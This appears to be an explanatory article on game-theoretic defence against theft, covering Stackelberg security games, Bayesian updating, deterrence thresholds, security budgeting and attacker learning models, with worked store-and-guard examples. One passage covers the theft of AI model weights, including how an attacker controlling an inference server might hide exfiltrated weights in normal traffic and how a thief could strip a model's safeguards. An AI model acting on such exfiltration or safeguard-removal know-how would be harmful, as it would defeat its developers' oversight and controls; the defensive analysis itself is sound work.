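# Game-theoretic defence against theft when attackers learn and defenders update

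## Why theft is analysed as a game

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest over something valuable. The defender has too little protection to cover everything at once and must decide how to spread it. The attacker learns what it can about the arrangement and decides whether, where and how to strike. The models come from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Researchers applied them to airports, ports and trains, and then to fisheries and to wildlife that poachers hunt, as De Nittis and Trovò recount in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2018). A newer application is the theft of the files that hold advanced AI models.

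### How theft differs from a flood

Suppose a museum keeps its paintings in two buildings on a flood plain. Raising one building onto higher foundations doesn't change the chance that the river reaches the other. But if the museum posts guards at one building to prevent burglary, burglars who notice them have a reason to try the other, so the guards change the risk there too. This shift to another target or method is called displacement.

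Whether a threat comes from chance or from an adversary affects how a defender should spend money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared the two cases, assuming that the benefit of protection is proportional to spending. The best policy against chance was to concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an adversary was to spread them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The policies differ because a storm hits the weakest site only occasionally, whereas a well-informed enemy targets it deliberately.

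Attackers choose how hard to try as well as where, and unlike rivers, they can adjust their effort in response to defences. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose any level of effort, not just whether to attack, and found that extra defence can raise or lower that effort. The attacker may cut back because the attack has become less profitable, or may work harder to make up for the lower chance of success.

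Some risk analysts don't think this calls for a separate theory. A standard formula in terrorism risk analysis multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the damage if it succeeds. Ezell and colleagues defended the formula by arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between terrorists and natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) dispute this claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who understands the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, so it carries out the third. The attacks that the experts ranked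 as most likely now have a probability of zero *because* the experts ranked them that way. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well as an expert one.

The multiplication is valid, but it is a mistake to fix the probability of attack before choosing the defences, as if it were rainfall data. In a game, the analyst calculates that probability after working out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence.

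How much this matters depends on who is attacking. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that doesn't know whether its opponent is strategic. The model works out a strategic opponent's attack probabilities from its response to the defences, whereas a non-strategic opponent doesn't respond in that way. Past theft frequencies may be a good enough guide to an opportunist who takes whatever is nearest the door, but they are a poor guide to a patient professional.

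### Players, payoffs and the order of moves

A game has *players*, here a defender and at least one attacker. Each player has a set of available actions, and each combination of actions gives every player a *payoff*, a number representing how much that player values the outcome. Payoffs can include money, secrecy, prestige and the resources spent on the attempt. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, but many thefts aren't like that. For example, a burglar may sell a family heirloom for a few hundred pounds when the owner would have paid thousands to keep it.

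In the version that De Nittis and Trovò set out, the defender has several targets and fewer resources (patrols, say) than targets. Write $x_t$ for the coverage of target $t$, meaning the probability that protection is in place there when the attacker strikes. An attacker who strikes an unprotected target gets a reward $R^a_t$, and one who runs into protection gets a penalty $P^a_t$. The attacker's expected payoff from target $t$ is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

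$$U^a_t = x_t P^a_t + (1 - x_t) R^a_t$$

The defender has an expected payoff of the same form, with its own reward $R^d_t$ for having protection in place and its own penalty $P^d_t$ for having left the target open:

$$U^d_t = x_t R^d_t + (1 - x_t) P^d_t$$

Suppose a target's loot is worth 10 to the attacker, capture is worth −5, and coverage is 0.4. The attacker then expects $0.4 \times (-5) + 0.6 \times 10 = 4$. If the only other target has an expected payoff of 3, attacking the first is the attacker's *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player is doing. If coverage of the first target rises to 0.5, its expected payoff falls to 2.5 and the best response becomes attacking the second target. This is displacement again, since the attack moves to the second target even though nothing about that target has changed.

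Coverage can lie between 0 and 1 because the defender can randomise. If a single patrol spends every night at the same door, that door has full coverage, but anyone watching can see which doors are unguarded. If the patrol instead picks one of three doors at random each evening, with equal probability, each door has a coverage of one third. A thief who has watched for a month learns the odds but still can't tell where the patrol will be tonight. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. It lets the defender divide a patrol's coverage among several doors even though the patrol can only be at one door at a time, but the coverages still can't add up to more than the number of patrols.

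The game must also specify what each side knows when it decides. In a *simultaneous* game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, though Zhuang and Bier point out that the two needn't act at the same moment. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. In a *sequential* game, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defence and responds. If the defender fixes a randomised plan in advance and the attacker observes the plan but not each night's draw, the defender has made a *commitment*. Game theorists call games of this sort Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who modelled a leading firm and its followers in 1934.

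Whether a real case is better modelled as sequential or simultaneous play depends on what the attacker can see. Anyone can see a fence, so building one counts as a first move by the defender. A secret change to an alarm system is closer to simultaneous play, at least until someone leaks it.

Most of these models also assume that both sides know the rules, including each other's payoffs. Zhuang and Bier call this assumption limiting but make it anyway, partly because earlier work found that the solution did not change radically when the defender was unsure how the attacker valued the targets. That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but it covers only one kind of uncertainty. A defender against theft usually doesn't know who the attackers are, how good they are, or whether they have already been inside.

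### Bayes' rule

The standard method for reasoning under that kind of ignorance is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that a hypothesis $H$ is true after some evidence $E$ has come in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(H \mid E)$ is the *posterior*, the probability after it. The change from prior to posterior depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

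Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief is probing its network. Its alarm goes off in 80% of weeks when a thief is at work and in 20% of weeks when nobody is, because employees trip it by accident. This week the alarm goes off. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would have a thief, and 80 of those would get an alarm. Of the 900 without a thief, 180 would also get an alarm. So 80 of the 260 alarms would be real, and the company should raise its estimate from 10% to a posterior probability of about 31%, which still leaves a false alarm more likely than not.

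A week without an alarm would have lowered the probability from 10% to a little under 3%. If the alarm goes off again next week, the 31% becomes the new prior and the probability rises to 64%. This assumes that the two alarms are independent, which they would not be if the same clumsy employee set off both.

Attackers can use the same rule, which causes problems even for a defender who reasons well. Brown and Cox construct a case with two possible attacks, of which the attacker can carry out only one. Both sides initially agree that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. On the shared estimates, B is the attacker's best response, so preparing heavily for B seems the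 obvious choice.

But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker chooses B; otherwise the attacker turns to A. Heavy preparation for B now saves 540,000 lives on average ($0.6 \times 900{,}000$), while light preparation for both saves 576,000 ($0.6 \times 800{,}000$, plus $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000$ for the cases where the attacker tries A and succeeds). Heavy preparation for B seemed the obvious choice but was wrong, even though the defender's probabilities were correct, because the attacker would act on different probabilities after investigating B.

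The result depends on how much the attacker's research can reveal. If research could only move B's chance of success from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, and A's from 0.3 to either 0.35 or 0.25, the attacker would choose B whatever it found, and preparing heavily for B would be right after all. If the attacker could settle both questions for certain, and preferred A whenever both attacks would work, it would choose A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.42, and neither with probability 0.28. A defender who doesn't know what research the attacker can do therefore can't determine a single correct probability of attack. Brown and Cox recommend planning for the worst case within the range of probabilities that the known facts allow. They object to leaving out the attacker's future information, but grant that an analyst could model it directly with decision trees or game trees.

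### Three kinds of change

Theft risks usually change too quickly for a single calculation to be enough. They change for three reasons, and confusing these reasons leads to bad decisions.

First, *the attacker learns about the defence* by watching patrols, testing alarms, bribing a guard, or remembering which attempts worked last time. Second, *the defender learns about the attacker*. Each incident or near miss gives some information about who the attackers are and what they want, so the defender's posterior changes even if the attackers' behaviour has not. Third, *the world shifts*. For example, the price of the stolen good collapses, a new tool makes an old lock easy to open, or a government decides that it wants the asset badly.

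Suppose a company records 40 attempted break-ins in one year and 20 in the next (illustrative figures). Thieves may have learnt that the building is well guarded and moved on to the neighbours, or they may have found a way in that leaves no record. The underlying rate may never have been near 40, in which case the first year was bad luck and the company is only now forming an accurate view. Or the goods inside may have lost half their value. The company can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right. It could safely dismiss some guards if the goods have lost value, but not if the guards are keeping thieves away.

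The distinction also affects how much weight the defender should give old evidence. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule estimates a fixed quantity, so an observation from ten years ago counts for as much as one from yesterday. If the world is shifting, old observations become less informative and the defender should discount them. If attackers respond to the defence, every record of past attacks reflects the defences of the time, and it may stop being a useful guide when those defences change.

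### Model weights and other assets worth stealing

The AI models behind modern chatbots are large networks of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between those units. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without repeating the training, given enough hardware.

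A thief can steal model weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place and the owner's inventory complete. The thief can then use the copy in private. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, but a model running on somebody else's hardware is much harder to observe, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an article about models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues call the publication of weights irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. Theft poses the same difficulty, since a thief who returns one copy may have kept another. The safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are often in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute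 the unrestricted model at scale. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, but this is weaker reassurance than it would be for physical property, because a copied file is not missed.

The value of stealing this asset also changes over time. The same report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. A narrower gap makes theft less valuable to someone who only wants a capable model, but it may do little to deter a state that wants the best model or wants to know how its rival's model works.

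Researchers have begun to model the problem as a game. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes an attacker who fully controls the server that runs the model and wants to send the weights to a partner outside. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system.) The defender benefits because the file is very large and the server's normal work, mostly matrix multiplication and text, is predictable. But the attacker has plenty of legitimate traffic to hide in, since users expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model each day. The paper deliberately excludes other routes, such as an upload through a developer's laptop or the physical theft of the machine, which is a fair way to isolate one problem. In practice, an attacker who finds the server well watched can go after the laptop instead, so anyone defending the whole company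 has to include those routes.

Thefts of cryptocurrency, nuclear material and wildlife are useful comparisons because defenders have had longer to study the thieves. Each theft removes something, whether coins from an account, metal from a store or a killed animal from the wild. Defenders have more attacks to learn from in some of these cases than in others. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers strike often and with little preparation, so rangers have far more attack data than airport guards do.

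## How a defender's commitment deters theft

A thief compares targets before choosing one, so a defender has to set the coverage of all of them together. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, define the Stackelberg security game formally. The defender has $m$ guards for $n$ targets, and one guard at a target stops any attack there. A plan is a list of coverages $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that satisfies

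$$0 \le x_t \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t x_t \le m.$$

The defender can achieve any list of coverages within these limits by choosing among actual guard postings at random with suitable probabilities, so they can work out the coverages first and the nightly rota afterwards.

Write $BR(\mathbf{x})$ for the attacker's best responses to the plan and, as before, $U^d_t$ for the defender's expected payoff if the attack falls on target $t$. The usual solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, a plan $\mathbf{x}^*$ and an attacked target $t^*$ with

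$$(\mathbf{x}^*, t^*) \in \arg\max_{\mathbf{x},\; t \in BR(\mathbf{x})} U^d_t(x_t).$$

The defender considers every possible plan and every target that the attacker would be willing to attack under it, and picks the combination with the best result for the defender. "Strong" means that if several targets attract the attacker equally, the attacker is assumed to choose the one where the defender loses least. Gan and colleagues justify this seemingly optimistic assumption by pointing out that the defender can lower that target's coverage by a tiny amount, which makes it strictly the most attractive.

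### Two stores and one guard

Suppose an owner has two stores and one night guard (all figures are illustrative). The stock is worth 10 to a thief at store A and 4 at store B. He loses 5 if caught at either store. If the guard is at A with probability $x$ and at B otherwise, the thief expects $10 - 15x$ from A and $4 - 9(1 - x)$ from B. The owner loses 10 if a theft at A succeeds and 4 if a theft at B succeeds, and gains nothing from an arrest.

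| Plan | Coverage of A and B | Thief's expected gain at A | Thief's expected gain at B | Thief's choice | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 1 and 0 | −5 | 4 | B | 4 |
| Split evenly | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | A | 5 |
| Guard in proportion to value | 0.714 and 0.286 | −0.71 | 1.43 | B | 2.86 |
| Make both equally attractive | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | B (tie) | 2.5 |

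Guarding in proportion to value overprotects A and sends the thief to B. To find the best plan, the owner works out her lowest expected loss for each target the thief might choose. If she wants him to go to B, she can raise B's coverage to 0.375 before he switches to A, for an expected loss of $0.625 \times 4 = 2.5$. If she wants him to go to A, she can raise A's coverage to 0.625 before he switches to B, for an expected loss of $0.375 \times 10 = 3.75$. She therefore chooses the plan that sends him to B. A computer can do the same for any number of targets by solving one optimisation problem per target and keeping the best answer.

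Both candidate plans here make the stores equally attractive to the thief. Gan and colleagues warn that making every target equally attractive is a shortcut that doesn't work in every game. For example, if the owner opened a third store with stock worth only 0.5, the thief would ignore it even unguarded, because he can expect 0.625 elsewhere, so any time the guard spent there would be wasted.

### Why it helps to move first

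If the owner randomises which stores he guards, the thief can't know which one is unguarded tonight. It is less obvious why the owner should let the thief learn the odds that each store is guarded.

Suppose the owner can't commit, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the Nash equilibrium of that game, the guard still divides his nights 0.625 to 0.375, but the thief has to randomise as well, going to A with probability 2/7 and to B with probability 5/7. If he went to either store more often than that, the owner would move the guard there. Her expected loss is 2.86, compared with 2.5 under commitment.

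The difference arises because, once the thief is heading for B, the owner would like to send the guard there every night. But a thief who expects her to do that will go to A, where she loses more. If she commits to the odds, she gives up the chance to outguess him, but he goes to B, as she wants. She therefore needs a way to stop herself from changing the odds later, such as having a computer draw the rota and forbidding managers to overrule it.

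Commitment helps here because the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. An arrest hurts the thief, but the owner gains nothing from it. If an arrest were worth 5 to the owner, the game would be zero-sum, and De Nittis and Trovò note that in zero-sum games the leader's best commitment gives the same result as the Nash equilibrium. The thief must also know about the commitment, since a secret patrol may catch a thief but can't deter one.

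### The deterrence threshold

Even under the best plan the thief expects to gain 0.625, so he still comes. To keep him away, the owner must push his expected gain down to zero at every store. Setting $U^a_t = 0$ gives the deterrence threshold for a target:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{R^a_t}{R^a_t - P^a_t}$$

For store A this is $10/15$, or 2/3, and for store B it is 4/9. The total is about 1.11 guards, which the owner could provide with one guard every night and a second on one night in nine.

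The existing guard would also be enough if the thief had to spend more than 0.625 on tools and a lookout before each attempt, if the penalty for capture were about 6.3 instead of 5, or if the defender moved some of A's stock off the premises until what remained was worth 6.25. Some attackers are much harder to deter. By the same formula, one who values the prize at 100 and capture at −5 will keep attempting theft until coverage passes 95%.

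Whether the owner should deter theft completely depends on what a guard costs. If a guard costs 3 per night, full deterrence costs her 3.33 and she loses nothing to theft. If a guard costs 8, full deterrence costs 8.89, and she does better to guard A on two nights in five, which makes A no more attractive than an unguarded B, and let the thief have B. That costs her 7.20 per night, of which 3.20 is wages and 4 is stolen stock. Full deterrence is best when a guard costs less than about 5.6, giving up B is best between 5.6 and 15, and hiring nobody is best above 15.

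The defender's best spending jumps at these points because a thief who calculates exactly is either fully deterred or not deterred at all. With just under 1.11 guards, he still comes, and she expects to lose about 2.2 at B. The small increase in coverage that reaches 1.11 removes that whole loss, so it is worth far more than the same increase just before it.

### The Gordon-Loeb rule

The best-known formula for security budgets has no thief in it, only a probability of attack. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. An attack comes with a fixed probability and, without further security, succeeds with probability $v$, the vulnerability. Let $L$ be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Spending $z$ lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from $v$ to $S(z, v)$, with diminishing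 returns. The firm chooses $z$ to maximise

$$[v - S(z, v)]\,L - z,$$

so it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of $S$, the best spending is always less than $1/e$, about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. It is often much less. With a 50% vulnerability and \$400,000 at stake, a function from one family gives a best budget of about \$41,000, or 21% of the expected loss. Under the other family, the firm should spend nothing on information that is already very safe or extremely exposed, because each dollar buys too little protection.

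Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed why the number $e$ appears. His proof assumes that $S$ is *log-convex* in spending, which means that each further dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. That is a natural result if the available protections work independently and the firm buys the most cost-effective ones first. Let $z^*$ be the best spending and $p^*$ the breach probability that remains. At that point the logarithm of the breach probability is falling at a rate of $1/(Lp^*)$ per dollar. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so at zero spending

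$$\ln v \ge \ln p^* + \frac{z^*}{L p^*}.$$

With $u = z^*/(Lp^*)$, this rearranges to $z^* \le vL \cdot u e^{-u}$. The bound follows because $ue^{-u}$ is at most $1/e$.

The bound can fail without log-convexity. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, yet the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. He started by assuming that some finite sum removes the threat altogether. In such cases, later dollars cut the remaining risk by an increasing percentage. When he also dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of $S$, the best spending could approach 100% of the expected loss.

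Gordon and Loeb limit the result in other ways. They assume that the firm already has some security staff and systems, so that new spending carries no fixed costs, and that it cares only about average outcomes. They also say that the model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. As Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, the formula counts only the firm's own losses, so a firm that follows the rule ignores harm to anyone else. Lelarge reached a related conclusion about computer networks, where one user's protection also shields others and self-interested users invest too little.

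For theft, the most doubtful assumption is that spending does not affect how often attacks occur. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to cover changes in the probability of attack and the diversion of attacks elsewhere. Modelling the attacker's decision would address this assumption more fully.

### The price of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, did this by simplifying a Cold War model of weapons deployment. Their attacker can try as often as he likes. Each attempt costs him $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, and a single success brings him $G$. With $y$ attempts he expects

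$$G\,[1 - (1 - s)^y] - cy.$$

He makes no attempt at all if even the first small amount of effort doesn't pay for itself. That happens when

$$s \le s_P = 1 - e^{-c/G}.$$

If an attempt costs a tenth of the prize, $s_P$ is about 9.5%. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering $s$ from its starting value $v$ to $s_P$ the *price of deterrence*. They keep the log-convexity that Lelarge's proof needs, so any violation of the 37% bound in their results comes from the attacker's choice of effort.

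In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain are both \$100,000, each attempt costs the attacker \$10,000, and a single attempt would breach the system half the time. On their assumptions about the price of security, full deterrence costs about \$23,900. Assuming an attack is certain, Gordon and Loeb's rule gives about \$17,900, which reduces each attempt's chance of success to 14%. That amount would be optimal if the attacker tried only once. But Ebel and Mitra's attacker would make nearly three attempts and get in 36% of the time. The defender would save \$6,000 but take on an expected loss of about \$36,000.

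Deterrence costs more when the starting vulnerability is higher. In this example, when a single attempt would succeed 80% of the time, deterrence costs about \$95,000, while a defender who adds no extra defence expects to lose about \$94,000. So at roughly this level of vulnerability, the best budget falls from nearly the whole value of the asset to zero.

A compromise would be worse than either. Reducing the success rate of each attempt from 80% to 50% costs about \$21,000, but the attacker responds by making 2.8 attempts instead of 1.7 (the model allows fractions), so his overall chance of success falls only from 94% to 86%. Under a different assumption about the cost of security, Ebel and Mitra found cases where partial spending is best, as it was for the owner who gave up store B. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) credit Ebel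 and Mitra with separating the spending that deters from the spending that is worthwhile, and apply the distinction to AI systems.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Ebel and Mitra assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains, and that ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. They acknowledge that real attacks and defences may involve large fixed costs. A defender who underestimates $G$ could spend almost enough to deter an attack and still face one, which is the most expensive mistake in the model.

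### When the defender doesn't know who is coming

So far the owner has faced one thief whose payoffs she knows. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game* she faces one of several attacker types and knows only how likely each is. Gan and colleagues define a type as a full set of attacker payoffs. If type $\theta$ has prior probability $p_\theta$ and responds to the plan by attacking target $t_\theta(\mathbf{x})$, the defender solves

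$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_\theta p_\theta\, U^{d,\theta}_{t_\theta(\mathbf{x})}.$$

The defender must choose one plan for all types of attacker, because she sets it before she knows which type is watching. Each type then chooses its best response to that plan.

Suppose that store B also holds the owner's customer records (the figures are again illustrative). A spy values the records at 20, has no interest in store A, and loses 5 if the guard catches him. The owner would lose 40 if he stole them. Under the plan that was best against the thief, B's coverage is only 0.375, so the spy would go there and the owner would expect to lose 25. To deter him, she needs a coverage of 0.8 at B, which leaves 0.2 for A. The ordinary thief would then rob A, at an expected loss to her of 8.

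| Chance that the intruder is the spy | Expected loss with coverage 0.625 and 0.375 | Expected loss with coverage 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 7.20 |
| 18% | 6.55 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 8.13 | 6.00 |

The owner should plan for the thief while the chance of a spy is below about 18%, and switch to deterring the spy when it is higher. No plan in between does better than both. With B's coverage halfway to 0.8, for example, the spy still comes and the thief has already moved to A. A small change in her estimate can therefore require a large change in her defence. If she is unsure whether the chance is 15% or 20%, better information about which attacker she faces may help her more than a few extra hours of guarding.

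### Airports and harbours

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, and his team built the first systems to put these calculations into daily use. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one of them, ARMOR, to randomise vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. ARMOR models the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The US Coast Guard later adopted a system called PROTECT for its patrol boats, starting in Boston. PROTECT uses quantal response, a model in which attackers are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

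Both systems were meant to stop terrorists rather than thieves, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. In Boston, evaluators compared patrol schedules from before and after the change and asked a team of mock attackers to assess the defences. Comparing schedules can show whether patrols became harder to predict, and mock attackers can report whether the new pattern would deter them, but neither method can measure how many real attackers stayed away.

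When attacks are rare, counting them doesn't settle whether patrols deter them. Suppose, for illustration, that a port would suffer one serious attempt every 20 years on average without new patrols, and that the patrols either halve that rate or do nothing. The chance of five years without an attempt is 88% if the patrols work and 78% if they don't. After five such years, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the patrols work at 53%. The evidence would favour deterrence by ten to one only after about 92 years without an attempt.

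With ordinary theft, a defender can learn sooner whether patrols deter thieves. If a chain of shops normally sees 20 attempts a year and effective patrols would halve that, a year with 10 attempts is about 21 times as likely if the new patrols work as if they don't. This assumes that nothing else changed and that staff notice every attempt.

Comparing the protected site with a similar one that kept its old patrols helps rule out other changes, but displacement distorts the comparison. If new patrols in one harbour send five smugglers to the next, the gap between the two harbours grows by ten, although nobody has given up smuggling.

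## How attackers learn about defences

The thief in the two-store example knew the guard's odds exactly, but real thieves have to estimate them, often by watching, and can get them wrong.

Suppose the owner has raised the coverage of store A to 0.70, a little above the deterrence threshold of 2/3 (the figures are illustrative, and store B is closed). A thief who knew the coverage would stay away, because he could expect to lose 0.5 on each attempt. But this thief has no idea how often the guard is there, so he starts from a uniform prior, which treats every coverage between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He then walks past on several nights and counts how often he sees the guard. If he sees the guard on $k$ of $n$ visits, Bayes' rule gives his estimate of the coverage (the mean of his posterior) as

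$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 2}.$$

Seven sightings in ten visits give an estimate of 8/12, exactly the threshold, so the attacker has nothing to gain by attacking. He attacks after six sightings or fewer, which happens by chance in about 35% of cases when the true coverage is 0.70. If he attacks at that coverage, his expected loss is 0.5, and the owner's is 3 because the guard is away on three nights in ten.

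Mistakes in the other direction help the owner, because coverage deters thieves only by shaping their beliefs. If she could manage a coverage of only 0.60, an attack would be worth 1 to the thief, but 38% of thieves who watched for ten nights would overestimate the risk and stay away.

An owner who worries about unlucky observers therefore needs a margin above the threshold. Coverage of 0.85 would cut the chance of a mistaken attack to 5%. Letting the thief watch for longer has a limited effect because 0.70 is hard to distinguish from 2/3, and after 100 nights he would still attack in 22% of cases. A reputation for good security can help more. If the thief's prior were as strong as having already seen the guard on seven of eight nights, he would attack in only 15% of cases after ten more visits.

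People may not start from a uniform prior. Kar (2017), in *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation*, showed 351 online volunteers a park divided into nine cells, with three rangers whose positions changed daily according to fixed odds. The volunteers watched for ten days. After each day they estimated every cell's coverage, and more accurate estimates earned them more. Existing models of belief predicted these estimates poorly. Kar proposed that people expect more rangers where there are more animals, and that seeing one patrol makes similar patrols seem more likely. A thief who reasons this way would expect a richer store to be better guarded even before watching it.

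Attackers can also learn from how a defender reacts. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) models an intruder in a computer network who begins with almost no information and has to guess how likely each action is to set off an alert. When the defender acts on a machine the intruder controls, the intruder uses that guess to revise an estimate of how strongly the defender believes an intruder is present, and relies less on the initial assumptions. Attackers may be unsure what a target is worth as well. In *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (2019), the attacker takes one sample of a target's value and updates a prior much as the thief does, while the defender has to choose what to protect without seeing the sample.

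A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has observed the odds of each target being guarded. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found that the defender can use the same plan either way if the attacker can strike only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Under these conditions, the best plan to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium plan. In the two-store example, the guard's odds were 0.625 and 0.375 with or without commitment. If the attacker can strike several targets at once, the two plans may differ, and the defender has to estimate the probability that the attacker has observed the odds.

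### Choices that are only roughly right

Even a thief with accurate beliefs may not pick the best target. Quantal response, the model behind the Coast Guard's PROTECT system, turns his expected payoffs $U^a_t$ into a probability of attack on each target:

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U^a_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U^a_s}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. When $\lambda$ is zero, he chooses at random, and as it grows he comes closer to always choosing the best response.

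This changes the owner's best plan. Coverages of 0.625 at A and 0.375 at B made the two stores equally attractive, and she relied on the thief to choose B. A quantal-response thief goes to each store half the time, which raises her expected loss from 2.5 to about 3.1. Gan and colleagues' remedy for ties, lowering B's coverage slightly, works only on a thief who notices tiny differences. With $\lambda = 1$, her best plan is to raise A's coverage to about 0.69, which gives an expected loss of 2.8.

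The deterrence threshold also becomes less sharp. Suppose the thief can stay at home instead, for a payoff of zero. If each store's coverage is exactly at its threshold, all three options are worth the same to him, and he attacks two times in three. If the owner pays for about 1.47 guards instead of 1.11, each store is worth −2 to the thief, but he still attacks 21% of the time. Coverage beyond the threshold keeps reducing attacks but never stops them entirely.

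A variant called *subjective utility quantal response*, or SUQR, drops the assumption that attackers multiply probabilities by payoffs. It replaces $U^a_t$ with a weighted sum of the things an attacker might notice about a target:

$$\omega_1 x_t + \omega_2 R^a_t + \omega_3 P^a_t,$$

where $x_t$ is coverage, $R^a_t$ the reward and $P^a_t$ the penalty. The analyst estimates the weights from past attacks. A person who avoids guards without doing any arithmetic would have a large negative $\omega_1$.

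In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues fitted SUQR to the choices of volunteers playing poachers. The weight on coverage came out positive, as if people were attracted to rangers. In fact the volunteers avoided the most heavily guarded cells but were willing to attack those with low or moderate coverage, a pattern that a linear weight couldn't represent. This error matters because the best defence against an attacker who likes guards involves no randomisation. When the researchers tested such a defence, it left 16 of the park's 25 cells permanently unguarded and did worse than every other plan tested in that round.

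Kar and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing $x_t$ with a perceived coverage

$$f(x) = \frac{a x^b}{a x^b + (1 - x)^b}.$$

In one experiment the fitted values were $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.6$. On that curve, a coverage of 0.25 feels to attackers like 0.17, and a coverage of 0.75 feels like 0.87. This is the reverse of the pattern in *prospect theory*, a well-known account of choice under risk in which people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. If the curve holds outside the experiment, thin coverage spread over many targets deters less than its true probability would suggest.

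### Success, failure and the next attempt

None of these formulas changes with the attacker's experience. Kar and colleagues added experience in a model called SHARP. It gives each kind of target a score $h_t$ between −1 and 1, based on how earlier attacks on it went. In each round the score is the number of successes minus the number of failures, divided by the number of attacks, and $h_t$ is the average over rounds. A target's appeal is then

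$$(1 - d h_t)\,[\omega_1 f(x_t) + \omega_4 D_t] + (1 + d h_t)\,[\omega_2 n_t + \omega_3 P^a_t],$$

where $n_t$ is the number of animals there and $D_t$ is the distance the poacher must travel. Coverage and distance put people off, so their weights are negative. After successes, the model reduces their influence and increases that of the animals. After failures, it does the opposite. In one worked example, a perfect record raises a target's appeal from about −0.3 to above 0.8, which makes it roughly three times as likely to attract an attack relative to a target whose appeal hasn't changed.

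The number $d$ controls how strongly past results count. In a five-round game it starts at 1/4 and rises to 1, because early results come from too few combinations of coverage and reward to be reliable. For combinations that nobody has faced yet, SHARP uses the scores of the most similar combinations that people have faced.

To test the model, Kar and colleagues recruited volunteers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each volunteer played a poacher setting a snare in a park of 25 cells with nine rangers. The screen showed every cell's coverage, reward and penalty, but not where the rangers would be that day. The experiment had 20 versions, combining five defence methods with four arrangements of animals. Between 42 and 49 people started each version, and an average of 38 completed all five rounds, which took a little over two weeks. Every version began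 with *maximin*, a plan that makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible. After each round the researchers refitted the behavioural models, computed new patrols and invited the same people back.

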